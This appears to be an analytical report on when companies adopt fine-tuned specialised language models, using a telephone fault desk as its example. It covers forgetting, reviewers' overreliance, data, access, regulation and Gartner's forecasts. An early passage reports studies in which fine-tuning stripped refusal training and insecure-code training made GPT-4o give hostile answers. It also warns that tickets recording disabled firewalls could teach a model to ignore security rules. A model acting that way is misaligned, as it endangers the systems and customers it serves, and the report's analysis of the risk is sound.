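Training for one task changes weights that the model also uses for others. Thomson Reuters' legal training lowered its model's coding test scores by four points, and continued pre-training on code weakened another model's earlier abilities. LoRA usually does less damage than retraining every weight. A fault-finding model can lose some general knowledge without harm, but an agent needs coding skill to search logs and must follow instructions such as "never restart a shared service without approval". The company should therefore rerun its general tests, as well as the fault tests, after each round of training.

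Model makers also train their models to refuse harmful requests, and fine-tuning can undo some of that training. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that this can happen even when the fine-tuning examples are harmless. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security holes. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about a fifth of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. The effect disappeared when the requests in the training data explained that the insecure code was for teaching, which suggests that the model had learned something broader than how to write bad code.

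Old fault tickets could plausibly cause a mild version of this. Engineers under pressure sometimes restore service by switching off a firewall or sharing an administrator's password, and the ticket records that the fix worked. A model trained on such tickets could learn that security rules don't matter much when customers are waiting. Removing these tickets would help. Keeping permissions in ordinary software outside the model would also help, because an agent then couldn't switch off a firewall even if it tried.

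### When technicians trust a wrong diagnosis

Many companies will keep a person in charge of the final decision. Rabanser and colleagues argue that the model can then be less reliable because the person can catch its mistakes, but their argument depends on the person still checking its work.

People often don't check an AI system's suggestions enough. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with a suggested rating that they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from about 82% to 46%. If technicians behaved the same way, the 2,000 wrong diagnoses a month at the fault desk would lead to about 1,600 wrong repairs with inexperienced staff or 1,080 with experienced staff. Diagnosing network faults differs from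 reading mammograms, and a technician can often test a diagnosis before acting on it, so the real figures could be much lower.

T-Tech's staff accepted about 87% of the clicks the model suggested but only 51% of the messages, so they did not simply approve everything. But a customer-service message is easy to judge at a glance, while checking a network diagnosis properly can take nearly as long as making one. A technician with a long queue therefore has a strong reason to accept the model's diagnosis without checking it.

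A more accurate model could make technicians less likely to catch its mistakes. They will keep checking if they find an error in every fifth diagnosis, but probably not if they find one in every hundred. The company could ask technicians to record their own first guess before they see the model's, or occasionally insert a diagnosis it knows is wrong and see who notices. Both take time, which makes human review more expensive and reduces the saving that justified the model.

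## What delays organisations that already have a working model?

Suppose the telephone company has a model that diagnoses common faults well and passes doubtful cases to a person. Most of the remaining work involves old records, access rights, maintenance, staff and contracts, and a better model would speed up only some of it.

### Records written for colleagues

Engineers write fault tickets for other engineers. A colleague may understand "Same as Tuesday, reseated card, OK", but a model can't learn from it which card failed or why. The evidence behind the ticket is often gone too. At the robot maker ABB, only about a fifth of the difficult tickets had complete logs.

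Some knowledge is never recorded in service tickets. The anthropologist Julian Orr followed Xerox's photocopier technicians for *Talking About Machines* (1996) and described how they solved hard faults by telling each other stories about earlier ones.

Managers often name data as an obstacle. Deloitte found that 72% of the leaders it surveyed about AI agents lacked unified, accessible data. Fierce Network's *Infrastructure AI stalls before ROI, research finds* reports that among IT operations leaders whose AI projects had suffered setbacks, 38% blamed poor or missing data and 38% blamed a lack of skills. These percentages measure how many managers reported a problem, not how long it delayed them, and managers may find it easier to blame data than a bad plan.

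Sometimes the records belong to the equipment maker, which may not share what its error codes mean or the repair histories of its other customers. Since September 2025 the EU's Data Act has given owners of connected machines, such as industrial robots, a right to the data those machines produce. The right doesn't cover what the maker infers from the data, such as a diagnosis, or equipment that mainly carries other people's data, which probably includes most of a telephone network.

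Someone also has to build a trusted set of solved cases for testing. If two engineers independently work through 500 old faults at an hour per fault, they spend 1,000 hours in total, or about six months of one person's time, before settling their disagreements. The engineers best able to do this are usually the ones on call. Even with 500 cases, a score of 90% has a margin of error of about 2.6 points either way. The specialised model in the earlier break-even example led by only 2 points, so a test of this size could easily miss its advantage.

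### Permission to look and permission to change

In the invented top-up outage, the agent needed logs, traffic figures, traces and a record of recent changes. In a real company, several teams may own these systems, and each has to agree to give the agent access. Gartner (2025) found that 48% of 253 heads of IT infrastructure and operations named integration difficulties as a top challenge in adopting AI, and 50% named lack of budget. ChapsVision, which sells agentic AI software, surveyed 740 leaders for *The State of Enterprise Agentic AI in 2026* and found that 38% feared giving agents access to sensitive data.

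An agent that can only read may leak data, but one that can change settings may also cause an outage, so a cautious company grants read access first. The rule for letting a model act alone sets the accuracy it needs for each repair, and the company must collect enough cases to show that the model meets it. If a model's true accuracy is p, the chance that it gets n cases in a row right is pⁿ, so to be 95% confident that accuracy is at least p, the company needs a run of correct cases long enough to bring pⁿ below 5%. The table uses the accuracy thresholds from the earlier example and invented numbers of cases.

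| Repair | Accuracy needed | Right diagnoses needed in a row | Cases a month | Time to collect them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart one customer's router | 50% | 5 | 5,000 | Under a day |
| Send a technician to a customer's home | 80% | 14 | 2,000 | Under a day |
| Change the settings of one mobile antenna | 90% | 29 | 100 | 9 days |
| Restart a billing service | 98% | 149 | 5 | 30 months |
| Change the settings of a central router | 99.9% | 2,995 | 2 | 125 years |

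A single wrong diagnosis of the billing service would raise the number of cases needed from 149 to 236, which would take almost four years to collect. For rare and expensive repairs, a company can't wait for a live record to justify the permission. It can instead replay old incidents, or buy from a supplier that pools cases from many operators. Software that reverses bad restarts would also reduce the number needed for the billing service to 14, or about three months of cases.

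### Replacing the model

Organisations have to get permission and run tests more than once, because the model itself changes. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports an October 2026 VentureBeat survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. In the survey, 47% said their company had replaced the model in a working AI system in the past year while keeping the application around it. Of these, 70% said the swap took a few weeks or more of engineering beyond changing the model itself, including 36% who said it took more than a month. Only 13% said it took almost no effort.

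The new model did at least as well as the old one for 55% of the organisations that switched. The other 45% either had to rework the application because performance dropped or went back to the original model. Engineers write instructions, tools and tests around how one model behaves, and Marshall suggests that these may need rework when the model changes. VentureBeat didn't ask which parts caused the trouble.

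VentureBeat didn't separate specialised models from general-purpose ones, but a specialised model needs another round of training before the swap can begin. PayPal fine-tuned a small model for a shopping agent during internal testing, and later decided to fine-tune less. Its head of AI product, Ren Zhang, told Marshall that the work takes a specialist team and that "you have to now fine-tune again with the new model". New equipment can force a telephone company to do the same work even if it keeps its base model. If retraining, testing and reconnecting take a month, and the company replaces its base model once a year and upgrades its network twice, the team spends a quarter of its year restoring what the model could already do.

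Replacing a fine-tuned model could be easier than replacing an untuned one, because a company that tunes each new model on the same examples also teaches it the answer format that the surrounding software expects. A company with its own copy of an open-weight model can also skip a generation, but OpenAI's fine-tuning customers can't when their base model retires. Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work, uses smaller tuned models for repetitive jobs such as matching freelancers to clients. A vice president there told VentureBeat that he would probably stick to the existing model in a production system.

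### How many pilots become routine

*Enterprise GenAI Pilots Fail to Move P&L 95% of the Time* (Blake, 2026) repeats the best-known failure figure, from MIT's 2025 report *The GenAI Divide*. That figure means that 95% of pilots had no measurable effect on profit, but a tool can be in daily use without measurably affecting profit. The MIT report also found that 20% of organisations had piloted an AI tool built for a particular task and 5% had put one into use, so about one in four organisations that ran a pilot went on to use the tool. For general-purpose chatbots, the share was about four in five.

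*Only 25% of enterprise AI pilots reach production, Deloitte finds* (The News International, 2026) also misreports a Deloitte figure as a share of pilots. Deloitte found that a quarter of companies had moved at least 40% of their pilots into production, which is little guide to an average pilot's chance of getting there.

Other rates come from Parloa, Gartner and the consultancy McKinsey. Parloa sells AI for customer service, and its figure appears in Blake (2026), *Only 21% of Enterprise AI Initiatives Scale to Production*. Gartner's rates come from two surveys, one of 782 IT operations leaders and one of 1,303 managers across business functions. The McKinsey source is Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui (2026), *The state of AI in 2026*.

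| Source | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| MIT | Pilots with a measurable effect on profit | 5% |
| Parloa | AI projects in production with measurable returns | 21% |
| Gartner, September 2026 | Organisations that had scaled AI across several business units or put AI first | 22% |
| Deloitte | Companies with at least 40% of pilots in production | 25% |
| Gartner, April 2026 | AI uses in IT operations that fully succeeded and met their financial targets | 28% |
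| McKinsey | Companies with revenue above $1 billion that were scaling AI agents | 40% |
| McKinsey | Smaller companies that were scaling AI agents | 22% |

Gartner's April figure is the closest to troubleshooting. Only 20% of those uses failed outright, and about half had partial or mixed results. Reading 28% as the share that survive would probably be far too pessimistic, since a company may well keep a tool that works but saves less than planned.

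Only the McKinsey figures in the table show change over time. The share of large companies scaling agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year, while the share of smaller ones stayed at 22%. Large companies can spread the cost of records, access and testing over more cases, so we would expect this difference if those obstacles matter. But even in networking, use doesn't always grow. Fierce Network reports that the research firm IDC found the share of organisations making substantial use of AI in networking had stayed at about 32%.

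### Faster diagnosis, same number of technicians

If a model diagnoses faults in seconds but repairs take as long as before, the queue for repairs may only get longer. The best measurement of this effect comes from software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who took up an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. With all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, developers saved 180% more code changes and worked on 50% more projects, but finished only 30% more releases.

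Demirer and colleagues explain the drop by the human work that remains, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that more of one makes up very poorly for a shortage of the other. Applied to a fault desk, with equal weight on diagnosis (D) and repair (R), both measured relative to today, that gives

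faults fixed = (½D⁻³ + ½R⁻³)^(−1/3)

If diagnosis rises by 180%, to D = 2.8, and repair capacity stays at R = 1, the desk fixes 24% more faults. Unlimited diagnosis would raise that only to 26%. But if the company also raises repair capacity by 20%, the desk fixes 47% more faults than it did originally. Once diagnosis is fast, the company may gain more from spending its next dollar on technicians or spare parts than on a better model.

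The equal weights are an assumption, and Demirer and colleagues warn that their estimates may not apply outside software. They also found no rise in the use of new apps, so some of the extra software went unused. A fault desk doesn't have that problem, because a customer is already waiting for every repair. Many faults also need no technician, and diagnosing those faster could shorten the outage by nearly all the time saved.

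### Whether staff use it

*Generative AI at Work* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, is the field study whose setting is most like a repair desk. It followed about 5,000 support agents who helped small businesses with software problems. A GPT model, tuned further for customer service, suggested replies during live chats. Agents with the tool solved 15% more problems an hour. New and less skilled agents gained most, while the best ones became slightly faster but their quality fell slightly. On average, agents followed only a little over a third of the suggestions, but that share rose over the months.

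Employers can change how quickly people start using a model. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed Danish workers in 11 occupations, including IT support and customer support. About 83% used AI chatbots where the employer encouraged it, compared with 47% where it didn't. Users saved only about 3% of their working time. The data come from 2023 and 2024, so today's tools probably save more, but the effect of encouragement has little to do with the quality of the model.

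Senior engineers are the hardest to persuade because they have the least to gain from the tool, yet the company needs them to check the tool's test cases and approve its access. Demirer and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which coding agents made experienced programmers 19% slower, though the trial used tools from early 2025. Xerox's experience suggests one way to win senior engineers over. In the 1990s it collected its technicians' repair tips in a shared database called Eureka, where other technicians checked each tip and the author's name stayed on it. A fault-finding model could similarly show which colleague's old ticket supports its diagnosis.

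### Who pays for a wrong diagnosis

If a model sends a technician to the wrong house, the telephone company pays for the visit, and whether it can recover the money depends on its contract with the supplier. New EU rules on defective products won't help it much. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes producers of software, including AI systems, liable for harm from defects even if they were not careless, and the law firm Wolf Theiss notes that it covers products that go on the market after December 9, 2026. But according to the European Parliament's summary, only individuals can claim compensation, and only for injury, damaged property and the loss of data they don't use professionally. A business customer that loses a day's sales has to rely on its contract.

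The directive matters more to suppliers. According to Goodwin's *EU Updates its Product Liability Regime* (2025), anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control also counts as a manufacturer. An equipment maker that fine-tunes an open-weight model and sells the result could therefore be liable for its defects.

Insurance may not cover the harm a model causes. Carrier Management (2026) reports that American insurers increasingly ask state regulators for permission to use standard exclusions for generative AI, one of which removes cover for injury and property damage. Insurance Journal (2026) describes a broader exclusion from the insurer Berkley that applies to errors-and-omissions policies, which normally pay for mistakes in professional work. It also quotes a lawyer who expects some insurers to cover the risk for a higher premium.

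The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, but those duties now start later than planned. According to the law firm Cooley, the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in critical infrastructure, moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. Duties for AI safety components inside regulated products start on August 2, 2028. AI in machinery, such as factory robots, mostly follows separate machinery rules instead.

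Most repair desks will probably fall outside the high-risk class. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* lists three conditions from the European Commission's draft guidelines for infrastructure AI to count as high-risk. The system must be a safety component, it must help run roads, critical digital infrastructure or a utility (power, gas, heating or water), and the authorities must have designated its user a critical entity. The Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives examples.

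| System | Draft classification |
|---|---|
| Manages trouble tickets for critical digital infrastructure | Not high-risk |
| Controls fire alarms in a cloud data centre | High-risk |
| Predicts maintenance needs on a gas pipeline that has separate safety systems | Not high-risk |
| Warns a power grid's control centre of likely outages | Not high-risk |
| Detects anomalies to support decisions on grid stability or shutdowns | High-risk |

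The two grid systems are hard to tell apart, and a fault-finding model for a power company could resemble either. Human involvement doesn't by itself take a system out of the high-risk class, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), systems that serve only purposes such as user assistance or service efficiency don't count as having a "safety function". But SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* points out that a system can still qualify if its failure would endanger people or property. An agent that can reconfigure a network carrying emergency calls is therefore less clearly outside the high-risk class than one that only reads tickets.

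The boundary may also move. The Commission promised final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy, a seller of compliance software. Addleshaw Goddard reports that the Commission is watching proposals to widen the infrastructure category to systems that keep services reliable, which would cover much more fault-finding. Systems in use before December 2, 2027 are exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly. It isn't clear whether retraining on a new base model counts as such a change, and a company that does this every year would face the question each time.

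## What have forecasters predicted, and how sound are their numbers?

Most published forecasts about specialised models come from the research firm Gartner, which sells advice to both buyers and sellers of technology. The table lists six of its statements. Most of them cover generative models, the wider group that includes language models and models that produce images or sound.

| Date | Gartner's forecast | What it counts | Starting point |
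|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | More than 60% specialised by 2028 | Generative models that companies use | None given |
| April 2025 | Small, task-specific models used at least three times as much as general-purpose ones by 2027 | "Usage volume" | None given |
| July 2025 | More than half specialised by 2027 | Generative models that companies use | 1% in 2024 |
| October 2025 | Over half specialised by 2028 | Generative models that companies use | None given |
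| December 2025 | More than 50% specialised by 2027 | Generative models that companies use | About 1% in 2023 |
| March 2026 | $131 billion by 2035 | Revenue, with or without applications | None given |

None of these has clearly fallen due, although "by 2027" could mean the start of that year, which is less than a month away.

### The same forecast with different dates

Gartner's *3 Bold and Actionable Predictions for the Future of GenAI* (2025) gives the 1% starting point for 2023, but Gartner's July 2025 release gives it for 2024. By the figures in the July release, spending on specialised models grew elevenfold in 2024, raising their share of spending on generative models from about 2% to about 5%. Their share of the models in use could still have stayed at 1%, but it seems more likely that Gartner changed the year without measuring again. Menlo Ventures' survey put the share of fine-tuned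 models at 9% in 2024. Some of those were probably tuned for an output format rather than a field, but 9% is far above Gartner's 1% for the same year.

The end date also changed. TechTarget reported the 60% forecast for 2028 from a Gartner conference. In July Gartner expected more than half by 2027, and in October Gartner (2025) expected over half by 2028. The July and October forecasts are compatible, since a share that passes half in 2027 will probably still be above half a year later. But Gartner would have had little reason to announce 2028 if it had still been confident of 2027, and it didn't explain the change in the October release. The December page gave 2027 again.

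Gartner's *Emerging Tech* (2025) goes further, stating in its August abstract that specialised models "are displacing LLMs" (large language models). A month earlier, Gartner had estimated that general-purpose models would take 92% of that year's spending on generative models. The full research is open only to clients, so outsiders can't see how Gartner measured displacement. The abstract also advises software companies, which are among Gartner's customers, to adopt specialised models.

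### What present evidence can test

The forecasts that count models are the hardest to test, because nobody has a list of the models companies use. By this measure, a telephone company with three general-purpose models and four LoRA add-ons tuned for sorting tickets would be 57% specialised, even if the add-ons handled only a small share of its work.

The April 2025 forecast at least concerns use. Specialised models would need at least 75% of the combined total to meet its threshold of three times as much use, but Gartner didn't say whether it meant requests or tokens. The invented company that gave its specialised model 90% of its requests but only 15% of its tokens would meet the threshold if use means requests, but not if it means tokens. The forecast also treats retrieval as a way to specialise a model, so it could come true without anyone training anything.

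Spending gives the best check so far. Gartner (2026) published these estimates in July.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised models | $1.6 billion | $4.9 billion |
| General-purpose models | $11.4 billion | $23.4 billion |
| Specialised share | 12% | 17% |

These figures partly support Gartner, because specialised models took a larger share of spending in 2025 than the 8% it had forecast a year earlier. But 17% is still far from half. If spending on both kinds of model kept growing at 2026 rates, specialised models would overtake general-purpose ones in about 2030. It may take longer, because growth in spending on specialised models has slowed much more sharply. Gartner said in July 2025 that general-purpose models would remain the largest area of spending in the coming years, so it evidently expects specialised models to be numerous and cheap.

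Gartner's 17% is also far above this report's estimate of 1% to 5%, mostly because Gartner uses a smaller total. It puts spending on models at about $28 billion, while Menlo's figures suggest roughly $100 billion. In dollars, Gartner's $4.9 billion is about the same as the top of this report's range. Gartner's category may also include specialised models for images or sound.

Gartner defines its $131 billion forecast inconsistently. Its web page about specialised models describes the sum as revenue from the models and the applications built on them. Gartner's *Next-Gen DSLMs* (2026), a description of a conference session, describes it as revenue from the models alone. An application usually costs its users much more than the model inside it costs to run, so these are very different forecasts. If the sum covers only models, spending has to grow 44% a year for nine years from the 2026 figure.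 If it includes applications, Gartner has published no comparable starting figure.

Other market forecasts differ even more. Intel Market Research's *Domain-Specific Language Model Market Competitive Landscape Expanding at 8.4% CAGR by 2034* (2026) puts the market at $3.45 billion in 2025, more than twice Gartner's figure, and at only $7.12 billion in 2034. The document is an advertisement for a paid report and doesn't explain the firm's method. Gartner's estimate for 2026 is already higher than the one implied by Intel Market Research's growth rate.

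In October 2025 Gartner put specialised models on its list of the ten most important technology trends for 2026. They are not on the 2027 list, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives in full in *Gartner发布2027十大技术趋势* (2026). The lists change every year, so this is weak evidence that Gartner has lost confidence in them. The new list does include "AI context platforms", which do part of the same job without training. These platforms supply agents with a company's knowledge while they work, according to Gibson's *These are Gartner’s top strategic technology trends for 2027* (2026).

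According to *“三道菜”看懂2027* (陶, 2026), Gartner also has a new forecast for a different kind of specialised model. It expects models built for numerical data to replace language models in 25% of prediction and modelling tasks by 2030. Nobody could score this forecast either until Gartner says how it counts tasks. An anonymous online tracker of Gartner's predictions lists the 2028 forecast for specialised models as too early to score, with a note that most companies still rely on general-purpose models.

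### Will AI resolve 80% of customer service issues?

In March 2025 Gartner (2025) predicted that by 2029 AI agents would resolve 80% of common customer service issues without a person, cutting operating costs by 30%. The forecast covers every kind of model, but it is relevant here because specialised models have gone furthest in customer service. Gartner gave no current percentage. It also didn't define "common", so a company could reach 80% immediately by counting only the issues its agent handled well. Fin's average of 67% in March 2026 suggests that companies that buy a good agent could reach 80%, though these are not typical companies.

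Gartner's later forecasts are more cautious, though none formally revises the 80%. In September, Gartner (2025) predicted that no Fortune 500 company would have eliminated human customer service by 2028. It also expected half of the organisations planning large cuts in service staff to drop those plans by 2027. In January, Gartner (2026) predicted that the cost of each case resolved by generative AI would exceed $3 by 2030, more than three times what Fin charges now. It attributed the rise to more expensive data centres, AI companies ending their price subsidies, and agents taking on harder cases that use more tokens. It added that full automation would be "prohibitively expensive for most organizations", and that new rights to speak to a person would raise the volume of human-assisted service by 30% by 2028.

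The 80% forecast could still come true, because the remaining 20% of common issues and all the uncommon ones would keep people employed. The 30% saving is much harder to reconcile with the January forecast that most organisations will give up trying to cut costs through automation.

Current evidence also counts against the predicted 30% saving. Gartner surveyed 275 customer service leaders in July and August 2026, and *AI ROI falls short for customer service* (Gibson, 2026) reports that only 4% of their organisations had achieved the return they expected from AI. *AI's effect on customer service headcount* (Gibson, 2026) reports that 21% of the leaders had cut staff because of AI, by an average of 16.7%. Averaged over all the organisations, that is a cut of about 3.5%. Some companies may have kept their staff and handled more cases instead, but few can be close to saving 30%.

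### The case for many specialised models

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), by Peter Belcak, Greg Heinrich and colleagues at the chip maker NVIDIA, makes the most detailed argument for specialisation. It argues that most of an agent's calls to a model are narrow and repetitive, such as choosing a tool, filling in its settings or summarising the result. Small models already do many of these jobs well enough, and a model with 7 billion weights costs 10 to 30 times less to run than one with 70 to 175 billion. A company can also log the calls as training data, group similar ones, fine-tune a small model for each group and repeat the process as new records come in.

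Belcak and colleagues examined three open-source agents and estimated that small models could take over between 40% and 70% of the agents' model calls. They didn't test this by switching the models. The estimate covers calls, not spending, and small models aren't necessarily specialised. Belcak works at NVIDIA, which sells chips for models of every size.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, argued in a 2026 interview on the podcast No Priors that many jobs don't need a model that knows everything. He compared models to animal brains, which vary because each species lives in a different niche. He acknowledged that little specialisation had happened so far, partly because it is hard to change a model's weights without losing some of its abilities. Eoghan McCabe, Intercom's chief executive, told VentureBeat that pre-training had become a commodity and that companies now competed on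 the training that comes afterwards, which requires private data. Intercom had just launched Fin Apex, so he was describing his own company's strategy.

All three arguments depend on private examples containing something that a general-purpose model can't pick up from instructions or retrieval, or can't use as cheaply. They also depend on the work changing slowly enough for a company to recover the cost of training before it has to train again. Both conditions seem plausible for customer service at Intercom's scale. They are much less plausible for a telephone company's rare faults, where there are few examples and new equipment keeps changing the problem.

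### The case for absorption

The opposite view is that general-purpose models will keep improving until there is little left for specialised ones to do. Its best-known source is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay in which the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers who built in their own expertise eventually lost to general methods that used more computing power. BloombergGPT's brief lead over general-purpose models fits the pattern. But Sutton was criticising knowledge that people write into a system by hand. A fine-tuned model learns from examples, as he recommended, so his argument counts against small training runs more than against specialisation itself.

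In a 2024 interview on the podcast 20VC, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned startups not to build products that only make up for the weaknesses of current models, because the next model would remove those weaknesses. He has an obvious interest in customers waiting for that model, but the jump in performance by Qwen's small open-weight models on Edge Delta's troubleshooting test shows that his warning can also apply to a company's tuned model.

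General-purpose models may also take over some of the work of the software around them. Arnold Gao, a research vice-president at Gartner, told Chinese journalists that companies would need coding harnesses less as models improved. He didn't expect companies to have less need for the large systems that run their finances and customer records, because these contain their business logic and industry knowledge.

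That distinction points to the assumption behind absorption, that a general-purpose model can get everything it needs about a company when someone asks it a question. The results at Bridgewater and C3 AI suggest that it can't when the knowledge is unwritten or takes practice to acquire. Absorption also requires general-purpose models to become cheap enough for high-volume work, and they could become more capable without becoming cheaper.

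How soon specialised language models spread into narrow professional tasks depends on the pace of general AI progress, and careful forecasters keep changing their estimates of that pace. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, tracked researchers' predictions of when AI could do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. Two of the best-known forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, moved their dates later during 2025, then earlier again in early 2026 after rapid progress at Anthropic.

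### What expert panels ask

Expert panels publish their questions and the rules for settling them, which makes their forecasts easier to check than Gartner's. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the largest such panel on AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports monthly forecasts from 339 experts in industry, universities and policy. The median expert expected generative AI to assist with 4% of American work hours in 2025, 8% in 2027 and 18% in 2030.

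The question will be settled by a series of studies from the Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis, or a similar source. Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?* copies the question, and its traders' middle estimate is between 20% and 25%. Manifold uses play money, and traders have bet very little of it on this market, so their estimate adds little to the panel's. Neither forecast separates specialised models from general ones, so an engineer's hour counts as assisted whether she uses ChatGPT or a model that her employer trained on its own fault tickets.

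Even the institute's figures need careful reading. The panel's report originally said that experts gave a 23% probability to a scenario of rapid AI progress by 2030. A post on *Introducing LEAP* (2025) pointed out that the institute had actually asked them what share of the panel would say in 2030 that this scenario best matched reality, and the institute then corrected the wording.

The institute has also checked some of its past forecasts. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores forecasts that 169 people made in 2022 on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Superforecasters, who have a proven record of accurate predictions, did about as well overall as experts in the relevant subjects. So a panel of AI engineers would not necessarily predict the spread of specialised models better than good general forecasters.

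The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 surveys cover AI as a whole. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents predicted outcomes such as economic growth and employment, which depend on how much work AI does and hardly at all on which kind of model does it.

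The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* is more useful for judging absorption, because its questions are about how fast general capability will grow. In spring 2026, the median expert on its panel expected that by 2030 AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take skilled people eight hours. The median superforecaster expected this by 2028. For the end of 2026, the median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters, up from 1.5 hours at the time of the survey.

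METR's measure of task length at 50% success doubles every 3.6 months. If the length at 80% success grew as fast, it would have gone from 1.5 hours to 3.4 in a little over four months, well before the end of the year. The panel therefore probably underestimated how fast general-purpose models would improve, and relying on its forecasts would probably lead someone to overestimate how long a specialised model's lead would last.

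## How can the spread be forecast from the evidence?

A forecaster can avoid the vagueness of Gartner's forecasts by picking a narrow quantity and deciding in advance how to measure it. For a telephone company's fault desk, a suitable quantity is the share of network faults in 2029 whose first diagnosis comes from a specialised model.

### Choose a share that someone can measure

A network fault here means a problem in an operator's own lines or equipment for which the operator opens a repair ticket. The first diagnosis is the first cause entered on the ticket, even if it is wrong, because engineers may argue about the true cause for months. A diagnosis counts as a specialised model's only if someone trained the model's weights further for telecoms or fault-finding and the model chose the cause itself. This excludes the telecom competition entry that relied on XGBoost.

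Counting tickets also means that the forecast measures spread by cases, not by tokens or spending.

In early 2030, a researcher could ask 20 operators to draw 200 random tickets each from the previous year and check what produced the first cause given on every ticket. If the true share were 4%, a random sample of 4,000 tickets would usually give an estimate between 3.4% and 4.6%. The real margin would be wider, because tickets from the same operator resemble each other. Operators would also have to ask their suppliers which model runs inside the software they buy.

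### Split it into three shares

The quantity is the product of three simpler shares:

share of first diagnoses = A × C × M

A is the share of operators that use any language model to diagnose network faults. C is the share of faults that the model diagnoses at those operators, and M is the share of those diagnoses that come from a specialised model. If A is 50%, C is 40% and M is 20%, the result is

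0.50 × 0.40 × 0.20 = 4%

No published survey gives any of these figures for telephone operators, so a forecaster has to estimate them from related evidence. McKinsey found that 40% of large companies were scaling AI agents, and IDC found that about 32% of organisations were making substantial use of AI in networking. T-Tech's customer-support system completed 45% of sessions by itself, though on standardised screens. Specialised models probably handle about a tenth of the tokens that businesses buy, and perhaps a larger share of cases. The same method applies to other tasks, with different inputs. In customer service, for example, C could start at 67%, the average share of cases that Fin resolved.

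Each of these figures could be badly wrong. The table shows how the 4% changes when one share varies across a plausible range and the other two are held fixed.

| Share | Middle value | Plausible range | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: operators using a model | 50% | 35–75% | 2.8–6% |
| C: faults the model diagnoses | 40% | 20–60% | 2–6% |
| M: diagnoses from a specialised model | 20% | 5–50% | 1–10% |

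Doubling any of the three doubles the result, so the share with the widest range matters most, and that is M. Multiplying the three low values gives 0.35%, and multiplying the three high ones gives 22.5%, but all three guesses would have to be wrong in the same direction to reach either figure. If the errors are independent, the high end of the result is about

exp(√((ln 2.1)² + (ln 3)² + (ln 10)²)) ≈ 14

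times the low end, where 2.1, 3 and 10 are the ratios between the ends of the ranges for A, C and M. That gives a range from about 0.7% to 11%. M contributes three quarters of the sum under the root. A forecaster would therefore learn more by finding out which models network suppliers are building into their products than by reading another survey of AI adoption.

Averaging across companies can distort the forecast. Suppose that half of the operators with a model give it 70% of their faults and use a specialised one for 35% of those, while the other half give it 10% and use a specialised one for 5%. C and M average 40% and 20%, which multiply to 8%, but specialised models diagnose 12.5% of these operators' faults because the heaviest users also specialise most. The result for all operators is about 6% instead of 4%. M therefore has to be a share of diagnoses, not an average across companies.

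### Compare it with the expert systems of the 1980s

Companies have tried to automate diagnosis before, using expert systems. These programs stored a specialist's knowledge as hundreds of if-then rules and applied them to each new case. Some of the best known did the same work as a fault desk.

General Electric built a program to diagnose faults in diesel locomotives. Its engineers Piero Bonissone and Harold Johnson described it in Denver Research Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in Maintenance*, the proceedings of a 1983 workshop. The program had about 530 rules, drawn from what a senior service engineer knew. A mechanic answered questions about the locomotive and its symptoms. The program listed the faults that could explain the symptoms, tried to prove or rule out each one, and prompted the mechanic for a measurement when information was missing. General Electric delivered a prototype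 to its locomotive division in July 1983 and planned to expand it to about 1,200 rules. Varma's *ICARUS* (1999) described a different General Electric system for locomotives, which worked from records of past repairs.

Bell's ACE looked for telephone cables that needed repair. *Are Maintenance Expert Systems Practical Now?* (Waldes, Lustgarten and Stolfo, 1985) explains that its 200 or so rules worked through the trouble reports in the company's repair database, so nobody had to type in symptoms. Under one rule, if a group of lines in the same cable had produced many complaints and most of the repairs had been in the terminal block, ACE looked for an address the repairs shared. It then emailed its findings to the relevant staff. Waldes and colleagues predicted "explosive growth" for such systems, although Stolfo had co-written an earlier description of ACE and was hardly neutral. *An Autonomous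 Distributed Expert System for Switched Network Maintenance* (1988) describes an AT&T program that went further. It fetched trouble reports and ordered measurements on long-distance lines by itself, with copies at both ends of a line exchanging results, much as an agent might today.

XCON checked computer orders at Digital Equipment Corporation. Customers often chose parts that didn't work together or left out essential ones, and XCON corrected the order and worked out where each part should go. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* reports that by 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy, and puts the saving at $25 million a year.

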